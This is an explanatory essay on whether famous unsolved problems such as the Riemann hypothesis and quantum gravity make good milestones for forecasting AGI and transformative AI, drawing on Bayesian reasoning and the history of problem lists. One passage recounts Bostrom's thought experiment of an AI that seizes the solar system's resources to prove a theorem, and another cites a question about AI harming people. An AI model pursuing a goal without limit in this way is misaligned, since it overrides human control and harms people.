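# Are landmark unsolved scientific problems good milestones for forecasting transformative AI?

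## What it means to use an unsolved problem as a milestone

A landmark problem is an open question in science or mathematics so famous that its solution would make news outside its own field. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur, was one until 2026. Quantum gravity, the search for a theory that reconciles Einstein's account of gravity with quantum mechanics, is still one. AI forecasters have long used such problems as milestones, reasoning that once a machine solves a particular one, machines will have become generally intelligent or the world should prepare for very large changes.

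Those are two different expectations, each with its own term. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. In 2026, AI systems solved several landmark problems, so we can now compare the idea of a milestone with what happened.

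### The proposals

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made his proposal on stage in Berlin on 24 September 2025, in a conversation over a live link with the physicist David Deutsch. According to TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that in a few years a model called GPT-8 "figured out quantum gravity" and could also "tell you its story of how it did it", including the problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on this one. Deutsch agreed that this would be enough to convince him. The headline of Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it …* mentions only solving quantum gravity and leaves out the condition that the model explain how it did so.

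For Deutsch, the story matters most. He holds that nobody can test for general intelligence the way an engineer tests software. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says we know that people are general intelligences by telling their story, and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" rather than turning prompts into output. So if a physicist typed in the problem and got back a correct theory, that would be a great result in physics but only part of what Deutsch agreed to, because the system must also have picked the problem and be able to explain its choice.

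Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different test in February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he suggested training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said that a system that could do this would be AGI. Physicists already know the answer, so the result would be far easier to judge than a new theory of quantum gravity. Researchers have since tried versions of the experiment.

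At the same summit, though, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, without mentioning any particular feat. He had stressed this range at Davos, where heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him as adding "And I mean all". He also said there that solving an equation or a conjecture falls short, because a new Einstein would have to come up with the groundbreaking conjecture. Passing the relativity test would show that a system meets his definition only if no system could find relativity while lacking the other abilities. Hassabis may be right that none could, but that is an empirical assumption, and his own complaint in New Delhi that impressive systems still sometimes fail at simple mathematics is a reason to be careful with it.

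The oldest of these proposals comes from the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano. Kitano (2016), in *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond*, challenged AI researchers to build a system that makes discoveries in biomedicine worthy of a Nobel Prize. Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, widened the field to science in general and set a deadline of 2050. He says openly that the prize is a symbol, and a single discovery would not satisfy him. He wants a continuous flow of discoveries from a system that works with a high degree of autonomy, makes strategic choices about what to study, and can explain the value of a finding and the reasoning behind it. These two kinds of explanation are close to what Deutsch required four years earlier. As a practical test of success, Kitano suggests the moment when the Nobel committee has to worry about whether a candidate is a person. His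 proposal is a target for people who build such systems, so 2050 is a deadline rather than a forecast.

The most recent proposal came after a proof had been announced. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a response from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since around 2000. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the single challenge most often named in advance as a warning sign" and said that people had been naming it for three decades.

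### Was the Riemann hypothesis a warning sign in advance?

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the words "in advance". If AI companies try a thousand open problems and announce the ones they solve, some of those will be famous, and some of the famous ones will turn out to have been easier than anyone thought. A run of successes therefore need not mean that hard problems in general are within reach. Yudkowsky concedes that this was a reasonable doubt about the earlier results of 2026. The doubt doesn't apply to a problem that people had singled out beforehand, because nobody picked it for being easy. This reply is weaker if people had singled out a dozen problems and AI solved only one of them.

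Most of the well-known older texts that connect the Riemann hypothesis with dangerous AI treat proving it as a harmful goal rather than a milestone. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that is told to prove the hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and refers readers to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) for a longer discussion. In these versions, the proof stands for any innocent-sounding task that a machine could pursue without limit, and its difficulty matters only because it gives the machine a use for more hardware. The story assumes an extremely capable system from the start, and the outcome for people on Earth is the same whether or not the system finds a proof.

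When an unsolved problem is used as a warning sign, by contrast, the arrival of the proof matters, whatever the system wanted. The clearest early example is a 2024 remark by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted by the mathematician Olle Häggström in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026). Sutherland said that he would not want to meet an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems". This is exactly the use Yudkowsky describes. However, Häggström takes the quotation from a November 2026 *Scientific American* article covering the proof, not from a 2024 text.

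Other early mentions treated the Riemann hypothesis as a measure of how good AI had become at mathematics, and did not discuss danger. In September 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus criticized an OpenAI employee for misleading the public with talk of AI solving the hypothesis. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, in a post that Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, asked whether gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad put an AI proof of it clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not."

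Häggström also offers a small caution about misremembering predictions. He had meant to cite a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as another early case, but on rereading it he found that Alexander's example was P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Once a famous problem has been solved, people can misremember predictions about famous problems in general as being about that one. Some people set a much lower bar for a milestone. The Memo, the newsletter that published *First ASI indicators achieved* (2026), keeps a checklist for artificial superintelligence on which resolving any major conjecture counts. Its author ticked that box in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane.

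This evidence supports a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. At least one mathematician had named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an alarming sign two years before it came, and several others had used it as a yardstick. Yudkowsky gives no count to support "most often". "Three decades" may be right, since old talks and mailing lists are hard to search, but the best-known texts from those decades are about a harmful goal.

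### Transformative AI and AGI

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, brought the term "transformative AI" into use in 2016. He defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone later proposed three levels. Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes one domain. Transformative AI changes most of social and economic life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI brings change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so this level is the closest to Karnofsky's definition.

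He deliberately left skills out of his definition because people can argue for much longer about what a machine understands than about whether the economy has changed beyond recognition. Most definitions of AGI instead list abilities, and some contracts use neither approach. Windows Central mentions an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that tied AGI to the ability to generate up to $100 billion in profit.

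A system can meet one definition without meeting the other. An AI that could only design materials, but did it so well that energy and steel became almost free, would remake the world economy. It would still be nowhere near AGI, because it could not hold a conversation or read a contract. A system that equaled a capable adult at every cognitive task but cost $10,000 an hour to run would be AGI by Hassabis's strict standard. Hardly anybody would use it, and the world would change little until the price fell. Hassabis expects the two to arrive together. In June 2026, he said at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. This is a forecast about AGI, and somebody could accept his definition but reject the forecast.

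Given this distinction, an AI that solves a landmark problem could lead to a transformed world by two routes. On the first, an AI that can solve the problem can presumably do everything else people do, and the economic effects follow from that breadth. The second route doesn't require breadth, and it is the one Yudkowsky argues for. He thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should carry over to any skill with a definite test, and that making better AI is such a skill. Häggström agrees that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research. If they are right, an AI could be hopeless at half of ordinary office work and still set off a transformation by speeding up AI research. Evidence that a mathematically brilliant system has gaps elsewhere therefore counts heavily against the first route but much less against the second.

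### Definition, indicator, trigger

People put a feat to three uses, often in the same sentence.

A definition by feat is a rule that a system counts as AGI if it achieves one named thing. Hassabis's remark about relativity and the headline version of Altman's question both have this form. The rule makes a strong claim, because a single system that achieved the feat but plainly lacked general intelligence would refute it. Failure at the feat shows very little, since almost no one could have discovered general relativity, and we still consider people generally intelligent.

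An indicator is an observable event that should change a forecaster's probability of some later event. The requirements are looser here, because an indicator can be useful even if it is sometimes misleading, though it has to come early enough. Yudkowsky's canary is an indicator. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment. That uranium would be short of weapons grade, but the announcement would be alarming because of what the same production line might produce next.

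A trigger is an event or measurement that sets off a duty under a contract, law or safety policy. The parties to a contract may have billions of dollars at stake, so a trigger needs resolvability above all, meaning that observers can agree promptly, by a stated procedure, that it has occurred. A trigger doesn't have to be profound. For example, exceeding a speed limit is a good trigger for a fine, even though it doesn't fully capture what makes driving dangerous.

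Solving quantum gravity, with Deutsch's condition, is a fairly serious candidate for a definition but would make a terrible trigger, because physicists could spend decades looking for experiments to decide between a new theory and its rivals. Somebody would then have to judge whether the system's account of why it chose the problem was its actual reason or a plausible story composed afterwards, which language models are very good at producing. The Riemann hypothesis would make a better trigger but a weaker definition, for reasons that depend on how mathematicians would check a proof.

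### Formal proof

An ordinary mathematical proof is prose written for experts. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such proofs often have gaps, rely on what the community already knows, and contain small mistakes. Other mathematicians read them and decide whether they are sound, which usually takes months for an important result. A formal proof spells out every inference in a language with fixed rules, so a computer can check each step. Lean is the language most mathematicians now use for this, and Mathlib is its shared library of definitions and theorems. A mathematician or an AI writes the argument in Lean, the software expands it into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each one. Leonardo de Moura (2025), who created Lean, stresses that users need not trust even the kernel, because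 they can export the proof and run it through checkers that other people have written in other programming languages, or write their own.

A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. A careless definition could make a famous conjecture trivial, and the software would still accept the proof, so human experts have to vet the statement. They could start early on the Riemann hypothesis because a formal statement of it went into Mathlib well over a year before anyone had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the formalization. In December 2025, the mathematician Jason Rute was already urging colleagues in the Lean Zulip chat (2025) to write down what they would require of anyone who used Lean to claim a well-known theorem, and to test a tool called Comparator thoroughly before they needed it.

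They needed it eleven months later, because Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) came out the next day. It found that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles, that the code proves that statement and not a similar one, and that several separate checkers accept the exported proof. Comparator and a second, independent tool both confirmed the third finding.

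This is close to ideal as a trigger, because even two companies in a lawsuit could have settled within days whether the event had happened. The remaining weakness is timing. Alpöge's own timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises, puts the result on 16 November, four days before the announcement, and he used a model that Anthropic had not released. A duty triggered by a public proof would have begun after the system that found the proof was already running.

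The same feat is a poor definition of AGI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, and a formal proof in Lean can't rule that out. The proof also doesn't meet Deutsch's condition, because Alpöge says he steered Claude to the promising starting point before it got further than he could. Shortly after the announcement, a colleague told Häggström that AI still lacks creativity because no AI has *posed* a question on a par with Riemann's. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, calls this moving the goalposts. The charge is fair against anyone who had promised to be convinced by a proof, but not against Deutsch or Kitano, who had asked for AI to choose the problem itself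 long before the proof existed.

The proof can serve as an indicator even if Claude did not choose the problem and is bad at unrelated tasks, such as helping with a wedding. A forecaster can still ask how much more likely such a proof was if transformative AI was close than if it was decades away.

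## How much a solved problem can tell a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 20%. She picks a landmark problem and estimates the probability that an AI will solve it in the next two years. If transformative AI is coming within five years, she puts that probability at 0.9. If it isn't, she still puts it at 0.3, because AI could get good at this kind of problem without transforming anything else. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.3, so a solution is three times as probable if her hypothesis is true as if it is false.

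Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the rule is:

odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. If the two years pass and the problem is still open, the ratio is 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, and the forecaster's probability falls to about 3%. Anyone who would treat a proof as a sign that transformative AI is near also has to treat a long wait for the proof as some evidence that it is further off.

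Now suppose researchers could also solve the problem with a narrow method that is useless for anything else. An AI might well solve it then even if transformative AI is decades away, so the 0.3 becomes 0.8.

| | No narrow method | Narrow method exists |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a solution if transformative AI is near | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of a solution if it is not | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood ratio of a solution | 3 | 1.125 |
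| 20% becomes, after a solution | 43% | 22% |
| 20% becomes, after no solution | 3% | 11% |
| Expected information | 0.18 bits | 0.009 bits |

The 0.9 is the same in both columns, and people who propose landmark problems tend to argue about that number. They say a truly general machine would surely be able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and they are probably right. But the update depends just as much on how likely the proof was without transformative AI on the way. A forecaster who put that at 0.05 would have a ratio of 18 and would go from 20% to 82%. People who agree on the ratio can still reach very different probabilities, since a ratio of 3 takes a skeptic from 1% to 3% and somebody who started at 50% to 75%.

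These inputs are judgments, not estimates from data. Yudkowsky (2017) made this point in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* about the board game Go, which a DeepMind program had recently mastered. He wrote that if we could watch a thousand Earths, we might find that a computer Go champion reliably appears ten years before AGI. We have only one Earth, so we can't estimate the 0.9 and the 0.3 this way, and Bayes' rule can only keep our judgments consistent with each other.

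### Expected information

The last row of the table shows how useful the question is before anyone knows the answer. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at 50%, 0.72 bits at 20% and zero at certainty. The expected information is how much of this uncertainty the forecaster will remove, on average, by finding out whether an AI solves the problem.

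Without a narrow method, the overall chance of a solution is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.42. A solution would leave her at 43%, with 0.99 bits of uncertainty. If the problem stayed unsolved, she would be at 3%, with 0.22 bits. Weighting these by 0.42 and 0.58 gives an average of 0.54 bits, so she expects to gain 0.18 bits. A solution would make her less certain than she was, because 43% is closer to 50% than 20% is. She still gains on average because she would be nearly certain if the problem stayed unsolved.

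With a narrow method, the overall chance of a solution rises to 0.82 and the average remaining uncertainty is 0.71 bits, so she expects to gain only about 0.009 bits, roughly a twentieth as much. An AI will probably solve the problem whichever hypothesis is true, so she learns almost nothing from a solution. She would learn more from continued failure, but that is unlikely, and even then her estimate would only drop to 11%.

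### What a good indicator needs

A good indicator has to be much more likely under one hypothesis than another, so that its likelihood ratio is far from 1. It also has to come early enough to give lead time, have a clear test for whether it has happened, and not be achievable by an easy method that works only for that problem.

Lead time, the time between an indicator and the event it is meant to predict, often conflicts with separation. If an AI ran most of the world's companies, the likelihood ratio would be enormous, but the transformation would already be under way. A less demanding feat can come earlier, but it is also possible in more of the futures where nothing much follows. Mathematical problems are appealing partly because an AI could solve one years before it could reorganize an economy.

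Resolvability matters because a forecaster can only update on what she observes. Suppose an AI produces an impressive-looking theory of quantum gravity, and physicists can't tell whether it is correct. The forecaster has observed only that an AI has produced an impressive-looking theory. An AI might well do that whether or not transformative AI is near, so the likelihood ratio for this observation may be barely above 1.

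A special route reaches the milestone without the general ability that people expected it to require. In the arithmetic it simply lowers the ratio, but it deserves separate attention because people are bad at spotting such routes in advance. Nobody knows beforehand how much thought a task requires or how easily a machine can do it without that thought, so the first impressive tasks that machines accomplish tend to be the ones people misjudged most. Yudkowsky calls this "adverse selection against AI accomplishments". He argues that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, we learned mostly that a machine can play superb chess using techniques that don't generalize easily.

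The forecaster can include this doubt in her calculation. Suppose she gives a 50% probability that a narrow method exists. A solution then raises her probability of transformative AI from 20% to 29%, and her probability that a narrow method existed from 50% to 66%. To learn which belief should have changed more, she has to look at how the system solved the problem. Yudkowsky did this for AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered Go. After reading the paper on its architecture, he concluded that it applied fairly general techniques to a special case, so he took it more seriously than Deep Blue.

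### Late choices and watched targets

Even a well-chosen landmark is much weaker evidence if people choose it after the fact. Suppose there are five famous problems, each independent and with the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The chance that AI solves at least one is almost 1 if transformative AI is near and 0.83 if it isn't. Learning that "AI has solved a famous problem" therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and raises the forecaster's probability from 20% to 23%. If she had named one of the five in advance and AI had solved it, her probability would have risen to 43%. With twenty problems, the ratio is practically 1.

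The lists in 2026 were much longer than that. On 6 October, OpenAI announced solutions to a large batch of open problems, and Häggström puts the number of manuscripts at 722. Anyone could pick the most startling solution afterwards and decide that it had been the real test. The batch can still be evidence if the forecaster fixes a list of problems beforehand and counts how many are solved. With the five problems above, she would expect four or five solutions if transformative AI is near and one or two if it isn't, so the count distinguishes the hypotheses much better than the best single result does. The solutions may not be independent, however, because one new method might solve several related problems at once.

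The other distortion comes from researchers aiming at the milestone itself. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government bases policy on them. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A landmark problem is an obvious target because solving it makes the news. Yudkowsky describes a conference panel at which he asked well-known AI researchers for the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. He adds that Hassabis was present, so they all knew that if they named something "insufficiently impossible", Hassabis would have DeepMind do it.

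When a company puts money and its best people into one problem, a solution becomes more likely even if transformative AI is no closer. Suppose a determined effort raises the probability of a solution to 0.99 if transformative AI is near and to 0.8 if it isn't. A forecaster who starts with a 20% probability that transformative AI is near would then move only to 24% after a solution, but would drop to about 1% after a failure. So when every leading laboratory is working on a problem, a forecaster learns more from their failure to solve it than from a solution.

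### Mapping what depends on what

So far the forecaster has picked her landmark by instinct. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a more systematic way to choose what to watch. It calls early warning signs "canaries", after the birds that miners carried to detect bad air.

The method starts with interviews in which researchers ask experts about what they know firsthand. A machine-learning engineer describes the limitations of the methods she uses every day, and a psychologist describes human capacities that machines lack. Each limitation becomes a milestone. The experts then draw a map in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. The canaries are the milestones with many arrows leading out of them, or the bottlenecks on the way to something important.

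In a trial run, Cremer and Whittlestone used 25 existing interviews with experts from fields including computer science and neuroscience. Their target was a machine that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures needed for economically relevant work, which is closer to AGI than to transformative AI. They identified three candidate milestones. One was the ability to form abstract representations whose parts a system can separate and recombine, which they thought would underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning and much else. The others were flexible memory and the ability to reason about things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

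The two drew this map without the group of experts that their method calls for, and they describe it as far from definitive. The map illustrates the method but gives no evidence that the method works. The candidates also have a practical weakness, because people could disagree for years over whether a system has "flexible memory" but can agree on whether it has proved a theorem.

Still, the map shows that solving a landmark problem can be a canary only because of the abilities a system needs to solve it. No AI capability depends on the Riemann hypothesis being true, so the theorem would sit at the edge of such a map with no arrows leading out. Yudkowsky's claim that the methods behind the proof will carry over to AI research would add an arrow from those methods, and someone could test it directly by checking whether they work there.

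Cremer and Whittlestone's approach also assumes a delay between one milestone and the next, but they accept that a canary capability could sometimes unlock the rest very quickly, leaving little lead time. They would rather monitor some false alarms than miss a real one, so they suggest a low threshold for calling something a canary. Setting that threshold requires judging how much worse a missed warning is than a false alarm, which a likelihood ratio doesn't measure. They warn that a good map of what AI needs next could help people build it.

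### Ranking questions by how much they would teach

The Forecasting Research Institute took a more quantitative approach in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot, and gave the new probability if each event happened. A conditional tree is a diagram of these events and the resulting changes in probability.

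The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters, all skeptical about extinction, spent about a minute judging each question. The questions that passed this filter went into a longer survey, and eleven experts answered parts of it.

The ranking used "value of information", which is the expected reduction in entropy from the worked example. McCaslin and colleagues report it as a percentage of the value of a question that would settle the matter completely. On this scale the forecaster's good landmark scores 25% and the one with a narrow method scores 1.2%. Very unlikely feats score low even when they would be strong evidence. Suppose a feat has a probability of 1% if transformative AI is near and 0.01% if it isn't. Its likelihood ratio is 100, and seeing it happen would raise her probability that transformative AI is near from 20% to 96%. But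 the question is worth only 0.004 bits, because the feat will almost certainly not happen.

The real questions scored low. The superforecasters' best question, at 6.3%, was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk. The second best, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of voting, banking or free movement by 2030. The most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites all scored below 0.3%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

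A likelihood ratio of 3 on an event with a 42% chance looks very informative compared with these. Even the landmark with a narrow method would have ranked sixth among the fifteen questions in the superforecasters' main ranking. The experts' scores went higher, but their best question reached only 15%.

The superforecasters expected to learn little from feats of general intelligence, while the experts' answers were mixed. One of the fifteen questions was about a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor on whether a machine will pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. It scored 0.27% with the superforecasters and 0.15% with the experts. Another question, on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, scored 0.14% with the superforecasters and 4.2% with the experts. That was the experts' third-highest score, though only four of them rated the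 question. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a related study by the institute, found that progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux, meaning a question whose answer would change people's minds.

These results apply only partly to landmark problems, because the outcome being forecast was extinction. Someone who is sure that AI will remake the economy and equally sure that it won't kill everyone could find a great mathematical proof informative about the first but not the second. The samples were also tiny, and single respondents drove the top scores. One superforecaster gave the event in the voting and banking question only a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant. The evidence that interviews produce better questions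 than popularity does is stronger than the evidence for the order of the ranking.

Many of the experts' questions about AI alignment joined two conditions, usually with an "and". McCaslin and colleagues suggest that such questions are probably the most valuable, because several weak signals can add up to a strong one. Deutsch's version of the quantum gravity test also has two conditions, requiring the machine to solve the problem and explain why it chose that problem. The extra condition rules out some specialized ways to pass the test, but it makes the question less likely to resolve positively and harder to judge.

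### Is there a fire alarm?

A forecaster with a good indicator can update on her own, but getting everyone else to act is harder. That difficulty is the main subject of Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, which begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. When students were alone, 75% reacted. When they were in groups of three, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10% reacted.

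Yudkowsky infers that people hold back for fear of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm removes this fear. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has too, so people can leave without embarrassment. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, and that the many signs of its approach would all be open to dispute until somebody had built it.

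Part of Yudkowsky's case is historical. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he ran one in 1942. Yudkowsky argues that not knowing how to do something feels the same whether success is two years away or fifty, and that anyone outside the leading project will know even less. He also complains that the signs AI researchers say would convince them that AGI is near, such as personally seeing how to build it with current tools, would come too late to be a warning.

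Katja Grace (2021), who founded the research group AI Impacts, agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but she doubts that alarms cure it or that people need them. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors stayed put even though a real fire alarm was ringing. She thinks alarms get people out of buildings for more ordinary reasons. They wake sleepers, make an unbearable noise, and give a nervous person something objective to point to. In schools and dormitories, an authority also insists that everyone leave.

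Societies have also acted on other dangers without waiting for an alarm. Grace cites the hole in the ozone layer. A few worried scientists investigated, a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences backed them, and national bans on the responsible chemicals followed. She sees the same gradual process in climate change and early genetic engineering. Some of her evidence about alarms is thin, including a month of tweets from people ignoring them, but the historical cases are a serious problem for the idea that societies do nothing until one unmistakable signal arrives.

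The two disagree most about the time before AGI. Yudkowsky expected people's uncertainty to stay roughly the same until very near the end, while Grace expected evidence and concern to build up together, so that people could choose when to act.

The Riemann proof gives each of them some support. The Lean check confirmed within a day that the theorem was true, but nothing comparable showed what followed from it. Four days after the announcement, Williams was still asking in a subtitle whether the proof was a "coal mine canary", and Häggström's colleague was explaining what AI still lacked. Yudkowsky's essay would lead one to expect this. His own talk of a canary is consistent with it, because a canary can be good evidence even if people disagree about what it means. Grace's slower process would take more than a few weeks to become visible.

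Grace also points out that people build fire alarms, decide in advance what they will mean, and arrange for somebody to enforce the response. A landmark problem could become an alarm in the same way if an institution committed beforehand to act on a solution. The solution wouldn't have to be strong evidence, just as a dormitory alarm empties the building even when the cause is burnt toast.

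## What became of famous lists of unsolved problems

Scientists have published lists of open problems since 1900. Hardly any of these scientists were trying to forecast machine intelligence, but a forecaster can use their lists to count failures as well as successes. The lists can be followed for decades to see how many problems people solved, how many they reinterpreted, and how long that took.

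### Hilbert's 23 problems

The German mathematician David Hilbert presented ten open problems at a congress in Paris in August 1900 and later published the full list of 23. By the end of 2026 they fell into five groups.

| Outcome | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians agree on the answer | 3, 7, 10, 11, 14, 17, 18, 19, 21 | 9 |
| They disagree about whether a known result is the answer | 1, 2, 5, 13, 15 | 5 |
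| One part has an agreed answer and the rest does not | 6, 8 | 2 |
| Open | 9, 12, 16, 20, 22 | 5 |
| Too vague to settle | 4, 23 | 2 |

Hilbert's third problem was whether one can always cut a solid with flat faces into finitely many flat-faced pieces and reassemble them into any other such solid of the same volume. Max Dehn showed within the year that the answer is no. He found a quantity, calculated from edge lengths and the angles between faces, that stays the same however one cuts and reassembles a solid. A cube and a regular tetrahedron of equal volume have different values of this quantity, so one can't be cut up and reassembled into the other.

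In his tenth problem, Hilbert asked for a procedure that would decide, in a finite number of steps, whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that there is no such procedure. They showed that for any computer program there is an equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program eventually stops. Alan Turing had already proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Hilbert accepted proofs of impossibility as solutions, so the problem counts as solved, but a prediction made in 1900 of when mathematicians would find the procedure could never have come true.

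The first problem, the continuum hypothesis, is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1940 that the usual axioms of set theory can't disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they can't prove it either, assuming the axioms are consistent. Cohen won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. Mathematicians still disagree about whether the problem is solved, because adding some axioms makes the hypothesis true and adding others makes it false.

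Hilbert's sixth problem was to find axioms for the mathematical parts of physics, starting with probability and mechanics. Andrey Kolmogorov supplied axioms for probability in 1933. In March 2025 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma derived the equations of fluid flow from Newton's laws applied to particles, which is close to something Hilbert had suggested. But Hilbert never said how much of physics would have to rest on axioms for the problem to count as solved, and physics has changed enormously since 1900. If the problem covers all of modern physics, it includes quantum gravity.

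So forecasters would have been left arguing about what counts as a solution for nine of the 23 entries, and another nine have an agreed answer. Even agreed answers can change. Josip Plemelj seemed to have settled the 21st problem with a "yes" in 1908, but in 1989 Andrei Bolibrukh found that the answer to a stricter version is "no". The eighth problem includes the Riemann hypothesis, which is now proved, and two other famous questions about prime numbers that are still open.

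### Smale's problems and the Millennium Prize Problems

In 1998, the American mathematician Steve Smale published a list of eighteen problems for the next century. He preferred simple, precise statements but made exceptions. His last problem concerns the limits of intelligence in people and machines. His eighth is to find a better model of how market prices adjust, so economists can disagree about whether it has been solved.

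By the end of 2025, mathematicians had fully settled three of the eighteen problems and half of another. One of the three was the Poincaré conjecture, about how to recognize a three-dimensional sphere. Researchers using AI settled three more in 2026: the Riemann hypothesis, whether the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, and whether there is a guaranteed fast method for linear programming, a common type of optimization. Levent Alpöge also used AI to refute the Jacobian conjecture, about when a polynomial map can be reversed, in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case is still open. Nine problems remain unsolved, two are partly settled, and the one about prices is in dispute.

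The Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Four of them were already on Smale's list. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and AI contributed the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results in 2026. The other four, including P versus NP, are still open.

Officially, though, only the Poincaré conjecture is solved. The institute considers a solution only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. It did not award Perelman the prize until 2010. Anyone who uses "a Millennium Problem is solved" as a milestone therefore has to specify whether a computer check of the proof is enough or the institute must accept it, because the two dates could be years apart.

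### Lists of topics

Vitaly Ginzburg, a Soviet physicist who shared the 2003 Nobel Prize, kept a list of important problems in physics and astrophysics for over thirty years. In *What problems of physics and astrophysics seem now to be especially important*, Ginzburg (1999) admits that his original selection was subjective. He added to the list in later articles, and *Physical minimum* (Ginzburg, 2007) contains a version from his Nobel lecture.

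Many of his entries, such as black holes, were subjects that nobody could ever "solve". Others had a clear finish. Physicists detected gravitational waves, another of his topics, in 2015, but they still don't know what dark matter is made of. Controlled nuclear fusion, also on the list, is partly solved. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had put in, but nobody has built a fusion power station. Detecting gravitational waves required detectors with arms kilometers long, and no amount of reasoning could have replaced them. When a landmark in physics depends on equipment like this, its date reflects construction and budgets as much as anyone's intelligence.

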